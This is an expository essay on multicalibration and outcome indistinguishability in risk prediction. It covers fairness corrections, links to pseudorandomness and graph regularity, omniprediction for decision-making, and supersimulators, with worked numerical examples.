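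Burhanpurkar and colleagues say that it is generally impossible to ensure or detect success. They also take no position on whether probabilities between 0 and 1 exist or whether there are only outcomes. One can still rank predictors by their squared error on enough fresh data. The scatter of outcomes around p* adds the same amount to every predictor's error, so the predictor with the lower error is closer to p*, but one can't tell how close. One can also calibrate on any demographic groups of interest along with the cells, which protects those groups even if the cells are useless.

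### True scores in an unfair world

Even a predictor that equals p* may be a poor guide to how people should be treated. In *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023) give the example of a talented journalist whose chance of success depends on whether her newsroom supports women or is hostile to them. A low score for her at a hostile newsroom would be accurate, but it would describe the newsroom as much as her. They call the name "Nature" "singularly inapt" because family wealth, racism and sexism are social forces.

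They therefore study corrective transformations, which are rules that turn each person's p* into the probability she would have in a better world. There are no outcomes from that world to learn from, and p* is unknown. They ask which rules still make it possible to learn a predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to the corrected probabilities.

A simple rule is to add 0.2 to the score of everyone in a disadvantaged group, capped at 1. If p* is 0.5 for every member, the corrected average is 0.7. If p* is 0 for a random half and 1 for the other half, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 1, and their average is 0.6. The data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which average to aim for.

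Another rule equalizes the average scores of two groups. In the earlier example, groups A and B had success rates of 70% and 30%. The rule multiplies each B member's chance of failure by 3/7, which lowers the group's average chance of failure from 0.7 to 0.3. This works whether everybody in B had a 0.7 chance of failing or 70% of them were certain to fail, because the result depends only on the average.

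Suppose each person's coin is tossed in advance and the result, 0 or 1, is treated as her true probability. Dwork and colleagues prove that a correction is learnable if and only if its results stay about the same on average after this change. If the results do change, a successful learning algorithm would show whether real uncertainty exists, which no finite set of non-repeating cases can show.

If they do, real outcomes can replace the unknown probabilities. In the example, a B member who succeeded keeps the outcome 1, and one who failed gets a new outcome that is 1 with probability 4/7. An ordinary multicalibration algorithm then trains on these outcomes.

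The condition excludes some well-known fairness goals, such as balance for the positive class, which requires that the people who go on to succeed have the same average score in both groups. In a deterministic world p* already satisfies this requirement, because everyone who succeeds has a probability of 1, but in an uncertain world satisfying it may require a large correction.

The theorem concerns which corrections can be learned, and someone still has to decide which correction is just. Under the equalizing rule, a member of B who was certain to fail gets a corrected score of 4/7. Nobody can check whether that would be her chance in a fairer world, because there are no data from such a world.

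## What pseudorandomness shows about predicting people

The idea of comparing two sources of data by what efficient tests can detect comes from the theory of pseudorandomness. Suppose a computer needs a billion random bits to encrypt a disk. It usually collects a few hundred truly random bits, called a seed, and runs a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches the seed into a long string. The result is far from truly random, because a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000,000 possible strings. But if the generator is secure, every efficient test outputs 1 almost equally often on its strings and on truly random ones, so the difference does not matter to anyone with limited computing power.

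A pseudorandom generator is a simple deterministic object that passes for a random one. Prediction reverses these roles. In Dwork and colleagues' example of Nature's halves, a score of 1/2 for everybody is a simple random model that passes for a world in which every outcome may be fixed in advance. The model's coin tosses stand in for a pattern that nobody can compute.

Complexity theorists had studied this reversed problem before anyone applied it to risk scores. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a "regularity lemma": for any function g, however complicated, and any collection of tests f, there is a fairly simple function h such that

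|average of f(x) · (g(x) − h(x))| ≤ ε for every f.

The function h is a simulator, a simple randomized function whose outputs are hard to distinguish from those of a more complex function, g. In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) point out that this condition is exactly multiaccuracy when g is the true probability, h is the predictor and each f marks the members of a group.

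Multicalibration gives a stronger guarantee. It divides the population into roughly 1/ε pieces, and in each piece that isn't too small, the tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from tosses of a single coin with a fixed bias. Casacuberta and colleagues use this to strengthen a classical theorem about hard problems. They show that in a piece where 30% of people have the outcome, there is a set containing at least 60% of the piece on which no test in the class predicts outcomes much better than a fair coin would. One can picture this set as the 30% who have the outcome together with an equal number of others whom the tests cannot distinguish from them.

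### Faked leaks and the size of a predictor

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, which Dwork wrote with Huijia Lin, Daniel Lee and Pranay Tankala, finds the same problem in cryptography. A smart card holds a secret key, and an attacker who measures the card's power consumption may learn a few bits that depend on the key in a complicated way. By the leakage simulation lemma, a fairly simple program that has the key can generate fake bits that no test in a chosen class can distinguish from the real ones, even if the test also has the key. A security proof can then replace the physical leak with this program.

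The key corresponds to a person, the leaked bits to her real outcome, the simulator to the predictor, and the faked bits to the modeled outcome. In both settings the tests try to distinguish the real from the fake, so leakage simulation amounts to outcome indistinguishability where the tests have no access to the predictor, and therefore to multiaccuracy.

Theorems about simulating leaks therefore also apply to risk scores. Cryptographers showed in 2018 that, in the worst case, a simulator must run the tests on the order of ℓ/ε² times, where ℓ is the number of possible outcomes and ε is the tolerance. For yes/no outcomes and a tolerance of 0.05, ℓ/ε² is 800. For hospital stays of 1 to 20 days and a tolerance of 0.1, it is 2,000. The theorem leaves a constant factor open. The multiplicative correction procedure described earlier makes about (ln ℓ)/ε² corrections, each of which may run a test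 on all ℓ outcomes, so it comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

The bound applies only to predictors that use the tests as black boxes, without exploiting how they work inside, and that run them only on the person being scored. All the algorithms in the literature on leakage simulation, multiaccuracy and multicalibration work this way, but a predictor that works differently might not be limited by the bound.

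A single pseudorandom generator of modest size can pass every polynomial-time test, including tests far more complex than itself. No predictor within these limits can do the same, because such a predictor must be more complex than the tests it passes. More demanding tests can therefore require a larger predictor.

### Who knows whom

The connection from fairness back to pseudorandomness concerns networks. In a large network of acquaintances, a sizable fraction of all possible pairs may know each other. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that the people in such a network can be divided into parts so that, between most pairs of parts, the links look as if they were placed at random with a fixed density. The number of parts needed depends on how much error is allowed but not on the size of the network. The network itself involves no chance, since two people either know each other or don't, so Szemerédi's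 theorem also describes a determined world with a simple random model.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* restates this as a prediction problem. An "individual" is a pair of people, and the outcome is 1 if they know each other. For any two sets of people, the pairs with one member in each set form a group. If 30% of the pairs between two parts know each other, the predictor gives every pair between those parts a score of 0.3.

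To compare the requirements, let Δ(S, v) be the modeled probability minus the real probability that a random individual belongs to group S, has score v and has the outcome. For yes/no outcomes, the fairness requirements and their counterparts for networks line up as follows:

| Requirement on scores | Quantity that must be at most ε | Counterpart for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | the largest value, over groups S, of \|Σ Δ(S, v)\|, summing over v | Frieze–Kannan ("weak") regularity |
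| Multicalibration | the largest value, over groups S, of Σ \|Δ(S, v)\|, summing over v | intermediate regularity |
| Strict multicalibration | the sum over v of the largest \|Δ(S, v)\| for that v | Szemerédi regularity |

Under multiaccuracy, a group's errors at different scores can cancel. Multicalibration prevents this by adding up the sizes of the errors across scores, for one group at a time. Strict multicalibration also adds up the sizes, but uses the worst group at each score, which may differ from one score to the next.

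Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan introduced weak regularity in 1996. It requires only that the densities predict the number of acquaintances between any two sets of people, up to ε times the number of all pairs. Intermediate regularity was new, and came from asking what ordinary multicalibration would mean for a network. If a division of the network satisfies one of these conditions, its scores satisfy the corresponding requirement, with ε replaced by some power of ε. The converse holds only for predictors whose level sets are exactly the pairs of parts.

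Szemerédi regularity can require far more parts than intermediate regularity. Intermediate regularity never needs more than 4^(1/ε²) parts, but for Szemerédi regularity, some networks need a number of parts equal to a tower of twos, 2^(2^(2^...)), whose height grows as 1/ε². A tower of just five twos has 19,729 digits.

### A different failure at every score

When predicting people, it also matters whether the worst group may change with the score. An example from the same paper, given here with 10,000 people in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, shows how. Everyone in row 1 has a score of 0.01, everyone in row 2 has 0.02, and so on up to 1. In row 30, the first 30 people have the outcome and the other 70 do not, and the other rows follow the same pattern. The scores are therefore perfectly calibrated over the whole population.

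Each row has one listed group, made up of the people in that row who have the outcome. In row 30, the group has 30 members, who all have the outcome but have scores of only 0.30. That is a bad error, but it has little weight in multicalibration because the group is only 0.3% of the population. By the paper's measure, no group has an error above 0.005, and the errors would be even smaller in a larger grid.

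But the same thing happens in every row except the last, where the score of 1 is correct, so each score from 0.01 to 0.99 is wrong for a different group. Together the groups contain 5,050 people, just over half of the population. All of them have the outcome, but their average score is 0.67. Strict multicalibration does detect this, because it averages the worst error at each score, and that average is about 1/3 here.

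This is a problem for anyone who wants to use multicalibration as a certificate of fairness. A court might detain everyone whose score is above some threshold, or a defendant might want to know whether her score of 0.30 means the same for her group as for others. The certificate limits each group's total error over all scores, but it guarantees nothing about the people who score 0.30. A strict certificate would cover all the listed groups at once for most scores. According to the paper, earlier multicalibration algorithms already achieved the strict version, although nobody had defined it.

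Rounding can also turn ordinary multicalibration into the strict kind, with a larger error. If there are 11 rounded scores (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on) and rounding moves a score by at most 0.05, the new error is at most 11 times the old error, plus 0.05. For the grid, that is 11 × 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.105, well below 1/3. But this seems to fix little. Rounding gives about ten rows the same score of 0.3, so the 30 people in the group from row 30 are now only about 3% of those with that score. They still all have the outcome, and their score is still 0.3. Strict multicalibration protects only groups that make up a reasonably large share of the people with a given score.

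(Rounding is no shortcut to Szemerédi's theorem either. It merges level sets, and the merged sets no longer correspond to pairs of parts.)

Targeting ordinary multicalibration, the weaker guarantee, can greatly reduce the data needed when there are many possible outcomes. The paper targets it directly, with an algorithm adapted from one for leakage simulation. For ℓ outcomes and a tolerance of ε, an earlier bound on the number of cases multiplied the logarithm of the number of groups by (ℓ/ε)^(4ℓ). The new bound adds that logarithm to a term of about (1/ε)^ℓ. With five outcomes and a tolerance of 0.1, the two powers are about 10^34 and 10^5, though both bounds contain further factors.

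### One set of scores for many decisions

So far the only requirement has been that the scores pass tests, but a clinic also needs them to lead to good decisions, and the same decision can mean different losses for different clinics. Omniprediction, which Gopalan and other colleagues introduced in 2022, requires one predictor to work for all of them. For any loss function in a large collection, choosing the action that looks best according to the scores must lead to an average loss at most slightly higher than that of the best rule in a chosen class. The predictor must achieve this even though nobody knows the loss function when training it.

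The original theorem assumed a form of multicalibration and restricted the shape of the cost functions. Later work showed that calibration over the whole population together with multiaccuracy is enough, and *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* gives a very short proof of this. Take any cost function with values between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the outcome, and any competing rule in the class. The argument is a chain of comparisons:

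real cost of acting on the scores ≈ modeled cost of acting on the scores ≤ modeled cost of the rule ≈ real cost of the rule

The first step uses calibration. The chosen action depends only on the person's score, and calibration means that scores and real outcomes have nearly the same joint distribution as scores and modeled outcomes. The middle inequality holds because each modeled outcome is drawn with the probability given by the score, so the chosen action has the lowest expected loss for each person. The last step uses multiaccuracy for the groups that the rule creates, each consisting of the people for whom it recommends a particular action. If calibration holds to within ε₁ and multiaccuracy to within ε₂, the expected loss from acting on the scores is at most ε₁ + ε₂ higher than from following the rule.

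The earlier example of 200 people shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the outcome is a relapse without treatment, which happens to 70% of group A and 30% of group B. A relapse counts as a loss of 1, and treatment, which always prevents relapse, counts as a loss of 0.5. With scores of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, the clinic treats only A, and the average loss per person is 0.40. Another clinic, where treatment counts as a loss of 0.2, would use the same scores to treat everyone. But if everyone has a score of 0.5, which is calibrated but not multiaccurate, the first clinic has no reason to prefer treating to not treating. If it treats everyone or no one, the average loss is 0.50, although the simple rule "treat A" would have reduced it to 0.40.

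A decision-maker can get nearly the best results available from a class of rules without knowing anybody's true probability, which is probably the most practical thing the theory offers. But the guarantee doesn't extend beyond that class. For example, if no rule in the class uses a blood marker that would identify the patients who relapse, a rule that uses it could do much better.

It also assumes that the loss depends only on the action and the outcome. If treatment is riskier for older patients, the loss also depends on age. The paper extends the proof to this case, but the scores must then be multicalibrated with respect to age and multiaccurate with respect to each rule combined with age.

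### Predictors that pass tests larger than themselves

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) shows that some predictors can pass tests more complex than themselves, provided that their size may depend on the function they imitate, although the lower bound on predictors suggests that none can. Suppose that n yes/no facts describe each person, that all combinations of facts are equally likely, and that a target function g assigns each combination an outcome. For every g, there is a size s, bounded by a fixed power of n, and a simulator with at most s logic gates that passes every test with up to s^100 gates, with a gap of at most 1/10 between real and modeled outcomes. Dwork and Tankala call this a supersimulator. Its existence was already implicit in the construction for code access in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, but nobody had explored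 what it meant for complexity theory.

The result seems to contradict a counterexample from the 2009 work on the regularity lemma. For any simulator size s, there is a target that takes only slightly more than n·s gates to compute, yet no function of size s matches it even roughly. A test that computes the target and compares it with the outcome refutes every simulator of size s.

Dwork and Tankala fix the target first and then look for a suitable simulator size, whereas in the counterexample the size s is fixed first and the target is chosen so that every simulator of that size fails. A somewhat larger simulator can succeed on that target by simply computing it. Another target might cause trouble at the larger size, but the theorem has to deal with only one target at a time.

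The proof uses the test-and-correct procedure, but the size limit on the tests rises as the simulator grows. The simulator starts very small, and each correction can raise its size to roughly the 100th power. As before, there can be only on the order of 1/ε² corrections, so at some stage no allowed test succeeds. The simulator at that stage contains only the smaller tests from earlier stages and does not call the large tests it passes, so the black-box lower bound doesn't apply.

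An auditor with far more computing power than the developer could not refute such a predictor by more than the tolerance. A test much larger than the predictor can compute the predictor's scores, so after suitable rounding the predictor is automatically close to calibrated and multicalibrated. It would also pass tests that query it a limited number of times.

The sizes are far too large to be practical. Each correction can multiply the exponent by 100, so s may have to be as large as n^(10^300). A table listing the outcome for every combination of facts has 2^n entries and makes no mistakes, and it is larger than this bound only if there are more than about 10^303 facts about each person. This is a worst case, and some targets are much easier. If the outcomes have no pattern that the tests can detect, a score of 1/2 for everybody works immediately. But the theorem gives no practical way to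 find the right size for a real population.

The tolerance of 1/10 is also loose. Scores for a group making up less than 10% of the population could be completely wrong, and every test for that group alone would still be within the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance makes the bound on s grow even faster, because 1/ε² appears in an exponent of the exponent.

Dwork and Tankala use supersimulators to study what a small random sample can reveal about g. Suppose a circuit of moderate size can decide from m cases whether g has some property, such as "at least a third of people have the outcome". They prove that, apart from changes to a small fraction of the outcomes, the property then depends only on the rates of the outcome within certain groups. A circuit larger by a factor exponential in m can determine which group a person belongs to. The number of groups can be doubly exponential in m but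 does not grow with the number of facts about each person. In a large population, no such procedure can check a claim about one named person's outcome, because changing that outcome would hardly affect the rate in any sizable group.
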